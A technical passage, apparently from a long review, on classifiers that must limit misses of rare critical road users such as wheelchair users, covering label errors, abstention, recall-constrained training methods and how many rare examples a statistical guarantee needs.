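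Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are critical, and annotators label all 100 correctly but mark 1% of the others as critical. The critical class then contains 99 mislabeled inputs and 100 real ones, so about half its labels are wrong. The reverse mistake has little effect on the common class. If annotators marked all 100 critical inputs as background, only 1% of the background labels would be wrong.

In the running example, the threshold with 5% of this contaminated class below it would be −1.28 instead of 0.36. The true miss rate would fall to 0.05%, which meets the limit, but the false alarm rate would rise from 36% to 90%, making the classifier useless. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work on two classes, where ignoring label errors made the error subject to the limit needlessly low and the other error too high.

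Mistakes in the other direction, where annotators overlook critical inputs, can break the limit. If they overlook the lowest-scoring 5% of critical inputs, perhaps because the people in them are partly hidden, the calibration set contains only the easier 95%. A threshold that misses 5% of that set also misses all the overlooked inputs, which brings the miss rate for the whole class to 9.75%.

Correcting such errors from the labelled data alone requires further assumptions. If half the crops labelled "wheelchair user" look like ordinary adults to the network, half the labels may be wrong, or the network may be unable to tell half of all wheelchair users from ordinary adults. Zhang and colleagues prove that different combinations of class distributions and error rates can produce exactly the same data. They resolve this by assuming that the logarithm of the density ratio between any two classes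 is a linear function of chosen features, and that annotators' mistakes depend on the true class but not on the individual image.

Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each true class and using these probabilities to update the class shares, the mislabelling rates and a weighted logistic regression. The resulting estimates go into Tian and Feng's method. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the limited error exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks as 1/√n. An earlier two-class method offers a high-probability guarantee like that of the umbrella algorithm, but users must know the mislabelling rates beforehand.

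The second assumption is doubtful for street images, since annotators are more likely to overlook a distant or half-hidden wheelchair than a near one. Rechecking the labels by hand may be the better remedy, because a rare class has so few examples that removing the false ones takes little work. Finding the examples that annotators overlooked is much harder, because someone has to search the images labelled as something else.

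### Leaving some inputs undecided

When two limits conflict, a classifier can still meet both if it may decline to decide. Rava and Gang use two thresholds. Inputs that score above the upper one go to one class, inputs below the lower one go to the other, and those in between stay undecided. For each true class, let E be the share of members that the classifier gets wrong and C the share that it gets right. The method limits

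E / (E + C)

which is the error among decided members of that class. Subject to a limit for each class, it leaves as few inputs undecided as it can.

To set the thresholds, Rava and Gang score a held-out calibration set from both classes and try every pair of thresholds from those scores. For each pair and class, they count e wrong and k right decisions and calculate

B = (1/α) ∫₀^α (r/α)^e ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr

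The integrand compares how well the counts fit an error rate r below the limit α with how well they fit α itself. A high average B is evidence that the true error is below α. A pair of thresholds passes if its B exceeds a critical value for both classes. The final rule uses the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the passing pairs, or a single threshold if these cross. It classifies at least as many inputs as any passing pair.

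Trying thousands of pairs would normally require a correction for multiple tests. Rava and Gang avoid this correction by proving that, within each class, one random process bounds the statistics of all pairs whose true error is too high. They set the critical value so that this process exceeds it with probability at most 2.5%. Both limits then hold at once with probability at least 95%, however poor the network's scores are.

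One of their simulations uses the same separation as the running example, with two normal distributions whose means are 2 apart. With both errors limited to 10%, someone who knew the distributions would leave 19.4% of inputs undecided. The method, with 500 calibration examples per class, left 42.2% undecided on average, but only 1.7% when the separation was 3. Across all the separations tested, it exceeded a limit in at most 0.5% of repetitions. Another method, which only matched the observed errors to the limits, exceeded at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions.

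The drawback of abstaining is clearer on COMPAS, the data on reoffending that Rava and Gang also used to test the umbrella algorithm. On the same 1,000 random splits, they compared their method with two versions of Learn then Test. The table shows the average share of people left undecided.

| Limit on both errors | Rava and Gang | Learn then Test, fixed order | Learn then Test, corrected for the number of tests |
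|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |

At the 20% limit, the method decided nobody's case in 570 of the 1,000 splits. By convention, the error rate is then zero.

### Abstaining in a moving car

A court can refer an undecided case to a person and wait, but a car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres every second, and driving on while it waits is also a decision. Uber's one-second delay before braking worked much like abstaining and carrying on by default. A remote worker can sometimes help, but the one who advised the Waymo car in Austin gave the wrong answer.

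A low error among decided cases says little about how many road users the car fails to recognise. In the running example, the best pair of thresholds for each limit treats critical inputs as follows:

| Limit on both errors among decided inputs | Thresholds | Recognised | Wrongly dismissed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 and 1.40 | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.09 and 1.91 | 54% | 3% | 43% |
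| 1% | −0.90 and 2.90 | 18% | 0.2% | 81% |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% raises the share of critical inputs that the classifier doesn't recognise from 27% to 82%. If the car ignores objects when the classifier abstains, all of these inputs are misses. Even at the 10% limit, the classifier would then miss 27% of critical inputs, compared with 16% for a classifier that has a single threshold at 1 and never abstains.

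In general, if R is the error among decided critical inputs, U the undecided share, and u the share of undecided ones that the car treats as harmless, then

total miss rate = R(1 − U) + uU

A limit on R alone does not bound the second term. Engineers can make u zero by treating every undecided object as a member of the critical class. The upper threshold then has no effect on misses, and the classifier behaves like one with a single threshold at the lower value.

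The upper threshold can still be useful if the car has a milder response, such as easing off the accelerator while it collects more frames. With thresholds of 0.36 and 1.64 in the running example, the car would brake firmly for 64% of critical inputs, slow down for 31% and ignore 5%. It would brake firmly for only 5% of background inputs and slow down for another 31%, whereas with a single threshold at 0.36 it would brake firmly for 36%. Whether slowing down is enough depends on the distance and speed, which the classifier's error rates don't account for. The 5% limit on ignored critical inputs depends only on the lower threshold, so the umbrella algorithm can set that threshold using only held-out critical examples.

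## Putting the recall limit into training, and how it compares with weights and margins

Any classifier that outputs a score can reach 95% recall if its threshold is low enough. A fair comparison of weights, margins and recall limits therefore holds recall fixed and counts false alarms. Several methods are designed to lower that count by building the recall requirement into training instead of relying only on a threshold set afterwards.

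Constrained training can help only because real networks learn imperfect scores, which can be good at one level of recall and poor at another. If a network learned the exact probability of the critical class, it would rank inputs by their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a threshold on that ranking would give the fewest false alarms at every level of recall, so constrained training could not improve on it.

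In the running example, critical scores follow N(2,1). Suppose a second network gives critical inputs a mean score of 1.58 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while background scores still follow N(0,1). Both networks score a random critical input above a random background input 92% of the time. This share is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate.

| Network | False alarm rate at 95% recall | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
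|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 37% |
| Second | 22% | 7% |

The second network is clearly better for a class the car must not miss, but neither AUC nor ordinary cross-entropy is designed to favour it.

### Why recall is hard to train for

Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Recall on the training set depends on how many critical examples score at least the threshold t. A tiny change in the weights shifts the scores slightly, but usually no score crosses t, so the count stays the same. The gradient of recall is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot use it to improve recall.

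The usual remedy replaces each yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−T(s − t))), where s is the example's score, t is the threshold, and T sets the steepness. Take a critical example that scores 0.3 below the threshold. With T = 2, the curve counts this miss as 0.35 of a hit instead of 0, but its slope of 0.46 is large enough for training to raise the score. With T = 50, the count is almost exactly right, but the slope is about 0.000015, so training barely changes the score.

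In a toy dataset from *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025), every threshold above 0.5 gives perfect precision. But with T = 2, the smooth version of precision never reaches 0.8, and this error makes a requirement of 0.9 look impossible to meet.

### Rate constraints

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, treat a recall limit as one kind of rate constraint, a limit on how often a classifier assigns a given set of examples to a class. They prefer constraints to penalties because penalty weights interact in unexpected ways when there are several goals. A requirement of 80% recall in India, for example, means the same thing however many other constraints the classifier has.

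The standard approach adds each constraint to the loss with a multiplier. Training then resembles a game in which one player adjusts the network to lower the total loss and the other raises the multiplier while the network breaks the limit. With neural networks, this game may never settle on a solution. Suppose training can find only two good networks, one with 90% recall and few false alarms, and another with 99% recall and many false alarms. A low multiplier favours the first and a high one favours the second, so if the minimum recall is 95%, training can swing between them indefinitely.

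Cotter and colleagues solve this by keeping both networks and picking one at random for each input. Using the second for 56% of inputs gives 95% recall on average. They prove that with m constraints, a mixture of at most m + 1 networks is enough. To deal with the zero gradient, they use a smooth substitute for the network's updates, which need a gradient, and the real count for the multiplier's updates. If recall is 95% by the smooth version but 91% by the real count, the multiplier keeps rising. They call this method the proxy-Lagrangian.

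The guarantee assumes a procedure that can find a nearly optimal network for given multipliers, which ordinary training only approximates. The random mixture is also awkward to use in a car because it would expose some wheelchair users to a network that misses 10% of them when the car also has one that misses 1%. Cotter and colleagues also tested versions that return a single network, but those have no guarantee.

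### Making critical examples outscore the rest

Sangalli, Erdil and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Optimization to Train Neural Networks on Critical and Under-Represented Classes*, constrain the ranking instead of the recall. Every critical example j has to outscore every background example k by at least d. The total shortfall for example j is

q_j = Σ_k max(0, d − (s_j − s_k))

and the constraint is q_j = 0 for each j. If F is any ordinary loss, and n_c and n_b are the numbers of critical and background examples, the training loss becomes

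F + (1/(n_c n_b)) Σ_j (μ_j q_j + ½ c q_j²)

This is an augmented Lagrangian: it has a multiplier μ_j for each critical example, as in an ordinary Lagrangian, and a squared penalty with coefficient c. The full update loop is:

1. Set every μ_j to 0 and c to a small value between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³.
2. Score a small batch of training examples.
3. For each critical example in the batch, calculate q_j against the background examples in the batch.
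4. Update the network's weights by one gradient step on the loss above.
5. Replace μ_j with μ_j + c·q_j for each critical example in the batch.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining batches. If the AUC on validation data has fallen since the last pass through the data, multiply c by 2 or 3.
7. Start the next pass, and stop after a set number of passes.

Suppose a critical example scores 0.60, three background examples score 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, and d is 0.25. The shortfalls are 0.35, 0.15 and 0, and their sum, q_j, is 0.50. With c = 0.001, the critical example's multiplier rises by 0.0005. If the example keeps scoring too low, its multiplier keeps growing and acts as a cost weight specific to that example.

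The squared term makes the method favour high recall. If ten pairs are in the wrong order, each with a shortfall of 1, and all ten involve the same critical example, its q is 10 and the square is 100, whereas if they involve ten different critical examples, the squares add up to only 10. The AUC is the same in both cases, but in the first, catching every critical example means accepting ten false alarms. Summing the shortfalls for each background example instead would reverse the preference.

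This loop doesn't use the miss limit α. Its constraint requires a perfect ranking, which is impossible when the classes overlap, and the engineer still has to choose a threshold afterwards.

### Penalising low ranks

Mohammadi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Ranking Regularization for Critical Rare Classes* that false alarms at high recall depend on where the lowest-scoring critical examples rank. They therefore sort each batch by score, with the highest score ranked 1, and add the average squared rank of the batch's critical examples to the loss.

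In a ranking of two critical and four background examples, the squared ranks of the critical ones sum to 1 + 16 = 17 if they come first and fourth, and to 4 + 9 = 13 if they come second and third. The unsquared ranks sum to 5 and the AUC is 0.75 in both cases, but catching both critical examples causes two false alarms in the first case and one in the second.

Ranks, like counts, don't respond to tiny changes in the scores. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore raise the critical examples' scores by a noticeable amount, sort the batch again, and use the difference between the old and new ranks in place of the gradient. If a critical example moves from fourth to second, the update raises its score and lowers the scores of the two examples it overtook.

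A batch of 32 images often contains no critical example, so the method also keeps a buffer of 32 critical images and adds it to every batch. New critical images replace the ones the network already scores highest, which leaves the difficult ones in the buffer.

### False alarms at equal recall

Both teams built two-class problems from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one rare image for every hundred common ones. This leaves about 50 rare training images for CIFAR-10, close to the 49 ambulance boxes in nuScenes, and about 22 for CIFAR-100. The table shows the false alarm rate at 95% recall for each loss alone, with Sangalli and colleagues' pairwise constraint added to it, and with Mohammadi and colleagues' ranking term added to it.

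| Loss | CIFAR-10: alone | Pairwise | Ranking | CIFAR-100: alone | Pairwise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45% | 34% | 26% | 63% | 49% | 42% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 52% | 48% | 39% | 59% | 53% | 60% |
| Class-balanced | 72% | 51% | 30% | 75% | 59% | 49% |
| Focal loss | 40% | 39% | 35% | 62% | 60% | 49% |
| LDAM | 48% | 42% | 26% | 70% | 59% | 52% |

Weights and margins seem to help little here. On CIFAR-10, weighted cross-entropy, class-balanced weights and LDAM all gave more false alarms than plain cross-entropy, and on CIFAR-100 only weighted cross-entropy was noticeably better. A margin loss that gives a margin only to the rare class did better, with a false-alarm rate of 36% on CIFAR-10. The pairwise constraint improved every loss in the table, and the ranking term improved all but one of the ten combinations.

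There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. With two rare images per four hundred common ones, the pairwise constraint lowered cross-entropy's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 only from 55% to 54%. Without its buffer, the ranking method reached 43.6% on CIFAR-10, barely better than plain cross-entropy. In the CIFAR experiments, the buffered images also counted in the ordinary loss, so part of the improvement may come from showing the network difficult rare images more often rather than from the ranking term. Mohammadi and colleagues took the other figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods.

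Their tests on photographs of skin lesions avoid both problems, since they ran every method themselves and kept the buffer out of the ordinary loss. The dataset has 584 melanomas among 33,126 images, or about one in 57. They give the imbalance as 1:176, which doesn't match these counts. The weighted cross-entropy results for the other methods repeat the CIFAR-10 figures exactly, apparently by mistake, so the table omits that loss.

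| Loss | 95% recall: alone | Pairwise | Ranking | 98% recall: alone | Pairwise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.9% | 41.8% | 37.9% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| Class-balanced | 59.5% | 59.5% | 44.9% | 67.2% | 60.8% | 57.8% |
| Focal loss | 47.3% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| LDAM | 48.2% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 65.6% |

The benefit is smaller than on CIFAR-10, and at 98% recall it disappears for cross-entropy and reverses for LDAM. The test set contains only about 117 melanomas, so at 98% recall two or three images determine the threshold.

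Sangalli and colleagues' medical data are even scarcer, with 300 prostate MRI studies for training, 100 for testing, and about one critical patient for every eight others. When the threshold was low enough to catch every critical patient, adding the pairwise constraint cut the false-alarm rate from 80% to 54% with cross-entropy, from 77% to 53% with focal loss and from 100% to 59% with LDAM. It raised the rate from 56% to 59% with weighted cross-entropy, which had the lowest rate without the constraint. Each of these rates depends on a threshold set by one patient, the lowest-scoring of about 13 critical patients.

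Driving software has many classes, and margins do better in the one test with more than two classes, which used all ten from CIFAR-10 and treated the rarest as critical. The classifier assigns an image to the critical class if that class's score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise picks the highest-scoring of the other nine. At 90% recall, the error on those nine classes was 34.7% with cross-entropy, 29.9% with LDAM and 29.3% with cross-entropy plus the ranking term. Combining LDAM with the pairwise constraint gave 28.5%.

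### An exact substitute for the count

Peng and colleagues maximise precision subject to a recall limit without approximating either measure. They give each training example an extra variable a between 0 and 1, which represents the decision to raise an alarm, and require

a = min(1, max(0, a + s − t))

With a threshold of t = 0.5 and a score of s = 0.7, the equation becomes a = min(1, a + 0.2), and only a = 1 solves it. With a score of 0.3, it becomes a = max(0, a − 0.2), and only a = 0 solves it. The equation holds exactly when a matches the classifier's decision, but the gap between its two sides changes gradually with s, which gives training a gradient. Recall and precision become simple formulas in the a values. The method adds a penalty for violating the equations or missing the recall limit, and raises the penalty's coefficient by 30% each round for a fixed number of rounds. The final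 solution can still miss the limit.

They compared it with TFCO, a software library based on Cotter and colleagues' work, and with weighted and margin losses. In their most useful comparison, they set every threshold on held-out data to reach 95% recall. One dataset, ADE-v2, contains sentences from medical reports, labelled by whether they describe a side effect of a drug, with 2.5 negative examples for each positive one. The other, MURA, contains X-rays of bones and joints, with a ratio of 15 to 1 in the training set but almost 1 to 1 in the test set.

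| Training | ADE-v2: recall | Precision | MURA: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 94.5% | 38.9% | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| Focal loss | 94.9% | 45.8% | 95.8% | 48.4% |
| LDAM | 93.9% | 39.7% | 95.0% | 49% |
| TFCO | 94.5% | 37.4% | 95.9% | 49.2% |
| Exact method | 95.2% | 58.5% | 94.1% | 52.7% |

On ADE-v2, these figures correspond to false alarm rates of about 27% for the exact method, 45% for focal loss and 60% for weighted cross-entropy. On MURA, the exact method has almost no advantage. Raising an alarm for every test image would give a precision of 48%, and at this recall none of the methods does much better.

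Even the ADE-v2 result may overstate the method's advantage. Weighted cross-entropy reached an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80 when Peng and colleagues tuned it for that score, but only 0.59 when they tuned it for 90% recall, so its settings in this comparison were probably poor. The gain may also not come from the exact equation. In the 90% recall test, replacing that equation with a sigmoid and keeping everything else the same raised precision on ADE-v2 from 68.4% to 73.8%, at almost the same recall.

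The method also processes the whole training set at every step and adds one variable per example. Peng and colleagues say it can't yet handle large datasets. For images and text, they trained only a final layer on features from an existing network. A driving team could try the same with a trained detector.

### Training through the calibration step

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) makes threshold calibration part of training. The method splits each batch in two. Conformal risk control uses the first half as a small calibration set to pick the highest threshold that keeps the expected miss rate within α. Training then lowers a smoothed false alarm rate, measured on the second half at that threshold.

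The difficulty is that the threshold moves whenever the network changes. If A is the false alarm rate and θ the network's weights, the full gradient is

dA/dθ = ∂A/∂θ + (∂A/∂t)(dt/dθ)

The second factor, dt/dθ, is the gradient of a single example's score, because the calibrated threshold always equals the score of one critical example. With 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit, for instance, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Raising this score allows a higher threshold and so fewer false alarms, and training concentrates on the example that currently sets the threshold.

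Yeh and colleagues tested the method on the gut-polyp images that Angelopoulos and colleagues had used for conformal risk control, where a miss is a polyp pixel that the network fails to mark. They compared calibrating an existing network directly with fine-tuning it first, using either weighted cross-entropy or the new method. The final calibration used fresh data in all three cases.

| Miss limit | False alarms, calibration only | After weighted cross-entropy | After conformal risk training |
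|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 81.1% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 58.0% | 38.5% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 15.2% |

Average miss rates were close to the limits in every case. The paper puts the average reduction in false alarms at 23–42%, while the averages in the table imply 27–45% relative to calibration alone. Because every version went through the same calibration, this comparison is the most direct evidence that training for a recall limit can beat ordinary training followed by a calibrated threshold. But it covers only one network and one task, which the paper calls tumour segmentation, and it doesn't include focal loss or LDAM.

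The gain came with a rise in cross-entropy on the test images, from about 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9, so the scores became much worse as probabilities. Applying the cost rule to them later would probably give poor decisions. Yeh and colleagues also trained a separate network for each limit, whereas an ordinary network needs only a new threshold when the limit changes.

### Why meeting the limit in training guarantees nothing

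Once a large network fits its training data completely, recall on those data is 100%, which exceeds the required minimum, so the recall constraint no longer influences training. The pairwise constraint also stops influencing training once every critical training example outscores the background by d, and the ranking term does so once all critical examples are ranked at the top.

Peng and colleagues' results on credit-card fraud show that a classifier can meet a recall limit in training but fall well short of it on new data. Their training set had 386 frauds among 227,845 transactions, and they required at least 90% recall. The exact method reached 100% recall and 99.9% precision in training, but its recall on new transactions was 67%.

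On MURA, in the version of the experiment with held-out validation images, recall fell from 90.0% on the training images to 74.7% on the test images. Most of the drop looks like overfitting. Recall was only 77.1% on the validation images, where precision was close to its training value, which suggests a similar class balance. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the different class shares in the training and test sets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because recall doesn't depend on class shares.

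Resetting the threshold on the validation images brought test recall back to 89.0% and lowered precision from 63.0% to 55.2%. With the same adjustment, weighted cross-entropy had 90.6% recall and about 54% precision, so most of the apparent advantage in precision had come from missing more abnormal X-rays.

Resetting the threshold to match the target gives no guarantee either. The umbrella algorithm and conformal risk control do, for a constrained network as for any other, provided that the calibration examples were not used in training or tuning. Yeh and colleagues therefore recalibrate after training, since the small calibration sets inside their training batches give no guarantee for the finished network.

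### How far the approaches combine

Most of these methods overlap or can be combined. The pairwise constraint requires a margin d, and its multipliers are loss weights that the algorithm sets for each example. Sangalli et al. and Mohammadi et al. both added their terms to existing losses. On CIFAR-10, LDAM with the ranking term had the lowest false alarm rate at 98% recall, 42.8%. A calibrated threshold can be applied after training with any of these methods.

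The recall limit, cost weights and margins are alternatives for the training loss, and the evidence favours methods that work on the lowest-scoring critical examples. Cost weights and LDAM sometimes gave more false alarms than plain cross-entropy at the same recall. Cross-entropy with a calibrated threshold is therefore a sensible starting point, and an extra loss term is worth keeping only if it lowers false alarms at the required recall on held-out data.

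How much a driving system would gain is uncertain, because the comparisons by Sangalli, Mohammadi, Peng, Yeh and their colleagues used small photographs, medical images, text and card transactions, not road scenes. In the running example, cutting false alarms from 45% to 26% at 95% recall would correspond to increasing the separation between the classes from about 1.8 to 2.3. Reaching a false alarm rate of 1% at the same recall would require a separation of almost 4.

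The approaches also have to share a limited supply of rare examples. Sangalli and colleagues had four settings to tune for their constraint, and on CIFAR-10 they used 100 validation images of the critical class, about twice as many as they used for training. They had enough images to do this because they had made the class rare artificially, by discarding images. A team with only 100 distinct ambulances would have to divide them between training, tuning and calibration.

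## How many rare examples a guarantee needs

Testing on 100 distinct ambulances may be enough to certify a loose limit on the miss rate but not a strict one. A short calculation gives the minimum number of ambulances needed for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### The zero-failure bound

Short of raising an alarm for every input, the most cautious choice open to the umbrella algorithm is to put the threshold at the lowest critical score in the calibration set, which leaves no held-out misses. This threshold breaks the limit only if none of the n held-out examples comes from the lowest-scoring share α of critical inputs, which for independent examples has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that at or below δ requires

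n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this is roughly 3/α. The table adds what the minimum costs in the running example.

| Miss limit α | Examples needed | False alarm rate at this minimum | False alarm rate if the distributions were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 55% | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 76% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 92% | 86% |

At these minimums, the classifier must catch every held-out example. With 59 examples, the true miss rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, which is a third of the limit. The third column shows the false alarms at that average. The result also depends heavily on chance, because a single example sets the threshold. In eight out of ten calibration sets of this size, the false alarm rate would fall between 41% and 82%. One adult mislabelled as a wheelchair user could push it higher.

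With more examples, the algorithm can allow a larger share of misses. At a 5% limit, it allows one miss with 93 examples and 38 with 1,000, and the larger set lowers the false alarm rate to about 41%.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, show that real datasets can easily be too small to meet the minimum. A standard lung cancer dataset has 181 patients, 31 of them with mesothelioma. Certifying a 5% miss limit for mesothelioma would take 59 held-out mesothelioma patients, almost twice as many as the dataset contains, and training would require more.

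A better network doesn't lower the minimum number of rare examples, because the formula doesn't depend on the scores. Rava and Gang prove the same for their method with abstention. If either class has too few calibration examples, the method leaves every input undecided, even when the scores separate the classes perfectly. A better network does reduce the false alarms that the caution causes. If the two means in the running example were 4 apart instead of 2, a miss rate of 1.7% would come with a false alarm rate of only 3%.

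Limiting the expected miss rate takes about a third as many examples. Conformal risk control needs 19, 99 and 999 examples for the three limits. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) derives almost the same requirement, n > 1/α − 1, for a related method. Fewer examples are enough because the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over calibration sets.

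### Why video frames are not separate examples

The formula counts independent examples. A wheelchair user filmed for 20 seconds has the same chair, the same clothes and much the same background in every frame. A network that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so all those frames together count as roughly one example.

Treating repeated boxes of the same person as independent can invalidate a guarantee. The nuScenes data card lists 503 wheelchair boxes, which could show as few as 13 people at about 40 annotated frames per scene. If they do, and the network gives each person the same score in every frame, an engineer who made this mistake would use the umbrella algorithm to allow 16 missed boxes and expect at most a 5% chance that the miss rate exceeds 5%. But the threshold would then be the 17th-lowest box score, which still belongs to the lowest-scoring person,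 so the actual chance is 0.95¹³, or 51%.

Real scores vary as a person approaches or turns, so frames do add something. A standard formula from survey statistics counts m frames of one person as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

examples, where ρ is the correlation between misses in different frames of that person. Forty frames are worth about eight examples if ρ is 0.1, two if it is 0.5 and 1.1 if it is 0.9. The formula describes how much an average varies, so it is a guide to planning and can't replace n in the bound. Counting people is the safe option:

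| Miss limit | People needed | Boxes, at 40 per person | Multiple of the nuScenes wheelchair boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,360 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 | 238 |

An engineer can still use the extra frames by calibrating on each person's lowest score, which limits the share of people the network misses in at least one frame. Calibrating on one random frame per person instead limits the miss rate in such a frame. Conformal risk control can also use every frame if the loss is the share of a person's frames that the network misses. It then requires only that the people are exchangeable. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves a similar result for predictions from repeated measurements, but that guarantee also holds only on average.

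People may not be the right unit either, because thirty wheelchair users filmed outside one hospital on one afternoon share the light, the camera and the street. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, deal with this by sorting 467 photographs of manual and powered wheelchairs into 192 groups. Photographs belong to the same group if they share an uploader, a web page or a burst of shots, or look nearly identical. They keep each group entirely in either the validation or the test data, and resample whole groups to calculate uncertainty.

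For their best network, this gives a 95% interval of 88.3% to 95.6% for accuracy. Treating the 194 test images as independent would give almost the same interval, because the groups average fewer than two images. With 40 frames per person, the two intervals would differ greatly.

### Assuming a shape for the scores

An engineer can work with fewer examples than the minimum by assuming a shape for the distribution of critical scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every example helps to estimate the mean and spread, and the engineer can extrapolate to a tail that no example has reached. In the running example, the engineer could use textbook tolerance limits for a normal distribution to certify the 5% limit from 20 examples, which the umbrella algorithm cannot do, and the false alarm rate would be about 65%.

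Tong, Xia and colleagues built a method of this kind. They assume that the features of both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, so any weighted sum of features is normal too. They then set the threshold from conservative bounds on the mean and spread of the critical scores. The method worked in simulations with too few examples for the umbrella algorithm, but its bounds can be very loose. In one simulation with 2,000 features and 300 examples per class, the method never exceeded the 10% miss limit in 1,000 repetitions, but its false alarm rate averaged 82%. The umbrella algorithm, using the same kind of score, had a false alarm rate of 25% and exceeded the miss limit in 7% of repetitions, where up to 10% were allowed. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions exactly, so only the loose bounds can explain the gap.

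With real images, the assumption itself is the bigger risk. Suppose that in the running example, one critical input in ten shows a half-hidden person, and the scores of these inputs follow N(0,1), like background. An engineer who fits a single normal curve to the whole class and sets the threshold for a 1% miss rate gets a true miss rate of 2.0%. Aiming for 0.1% gives 0.36%. The error grows relative to the target miss rate as the target gets stricter, and more data doesn't remove it. A few dozen examples are too few to reveal that the fitted curve's tail has the wrong shape.

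Tong, Xia and colleagues also offer a way to use scarce examples better without assuming the shape of the distribution. They try withholding nine different proportions of the critical examples for calibration, rather than always half, and keep the one with the fewest false alarms in cross-validation. They acknowledge that the guarantee is proved only for a proportion fixed in advance, not for one chosen anew for each dataset.

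### Pooling, collecting and synthesising examples

Pooling similar classes immediately gives a larger sample. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices together have 1,970 boxes in nuScenes. But the limit then applies to the pool as a whole. Wheelchairs make up about a quarter of it, so a 5% limit would permit a miss rate of almost 20% for wheelchair users if the network never missed the other two classes. In general, under a limit α, a class that makes up a share s of the pool can have a miss rate as high as α/s. Pooling is reasonable when the car should treat all classes in the pool alike and there is some evidence that the network misses them equally often.

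Collecting more real examples avoids that problem and is feasible for some classes. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded in dense urban areas to capture cyclists and e-scooter riders, contains 5,091 boxes around e-scooter riders in 8,706 images. The images come from 1,984 scenes, so the number of independent examples is again much lower than the number of boxes.

Companies with fleets can collect more rare examples. *The nuScenes dataset for autonomous driving*, a page from the annotation company Segments.ai, lists 40,000 annotated frames, which at two a second cover about five and a half hours. Even at a rate of 13 wheelchair users in that time, a fleet would encounter 299 in about 130 hours of similar driving and 2,995 in about 1,300. Ordinary driving, where rare classes are probably scarcer than in nuScenes, might take ten times as long, but a large fleet could still drive that much.

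Finding wheelchair users in the recordings is harder than encountering them on the road. If engineers search with the network they intend to calibrate, they will mostly find the wheelchair users it already recognises, and the calibration set will leave out the cases it misses. Searching only where the class is common can leave out other settings. *PMMA* notes that an existing dataset of people with mobility aids, filmed inside a hospital, lacks the variety of outdoor scenes.

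Synthetic images are cheap and come in any number, but a threshold calibrated on them carries a guarantee about synthetic wheelchair users. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two score distributions, real and synthetic, give to any event, then

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + d

so a 1% limit on synthetic images with d at 4% guarantees only 5% on real ones. Measuring d takes real examples, which are what the engineer lacks. A better use for synthetic images is in training, where they need no guarantee and can free real examples for calibration.

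### Classes with no calibration examples

When n = 0, the bound is (1 − α)⁰ = 1, so it places no restriction on the chance of exceeding the limit. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) ask whether the trained network can suggest a threshold for a class with n = 0. They work with prediction sets, short lists of labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. A miss corresponds to a list that omits the true class.

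For classes with calibration data, the method first measures how far each class's own threshold lies from the shared one. It then fits a regression that predicts this difference from nine numbers, mostly about the network's last layer, such as how close a class's weights lie to those of other classes. Classes whose weights lie close to others are easier to confuse and tend to need a looser threshold. Finally, the method applies about a tenth of the predicted difference to every class, including those without calibration data, and shifts all thresholds together to restore the 90% average.

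One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the calibration data for 300 classes deleted. The method raised coverage of the worst of these classes by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without changing the average length of the lists. None of eight existing methods produced a clear improvement. Simply grouping classes with similar weights raised coverage by 5.4 points, although that interval included zero.

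The gain is far too small for a safety case. In the first of the five data splits, coverage of the worst class rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, so the lists still left out the true label almost a third of the time. With a 99% target, there was no gain. The test conditions also favored the method, because the 300 classes had plenty of training images and lacked only calibration data. When Octadion and colleagues perturbed the weights by as much as the weights of truly rare classes differ, the method slightly lowered coverage.

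They state that no procedure can bound coverage for an individual class without examples of that class. At best, a guarantee could cover a neighbourhood of similar classes. This would be pooling, with groups determined by the network's weights.

### A floor that failed in 46% of splits

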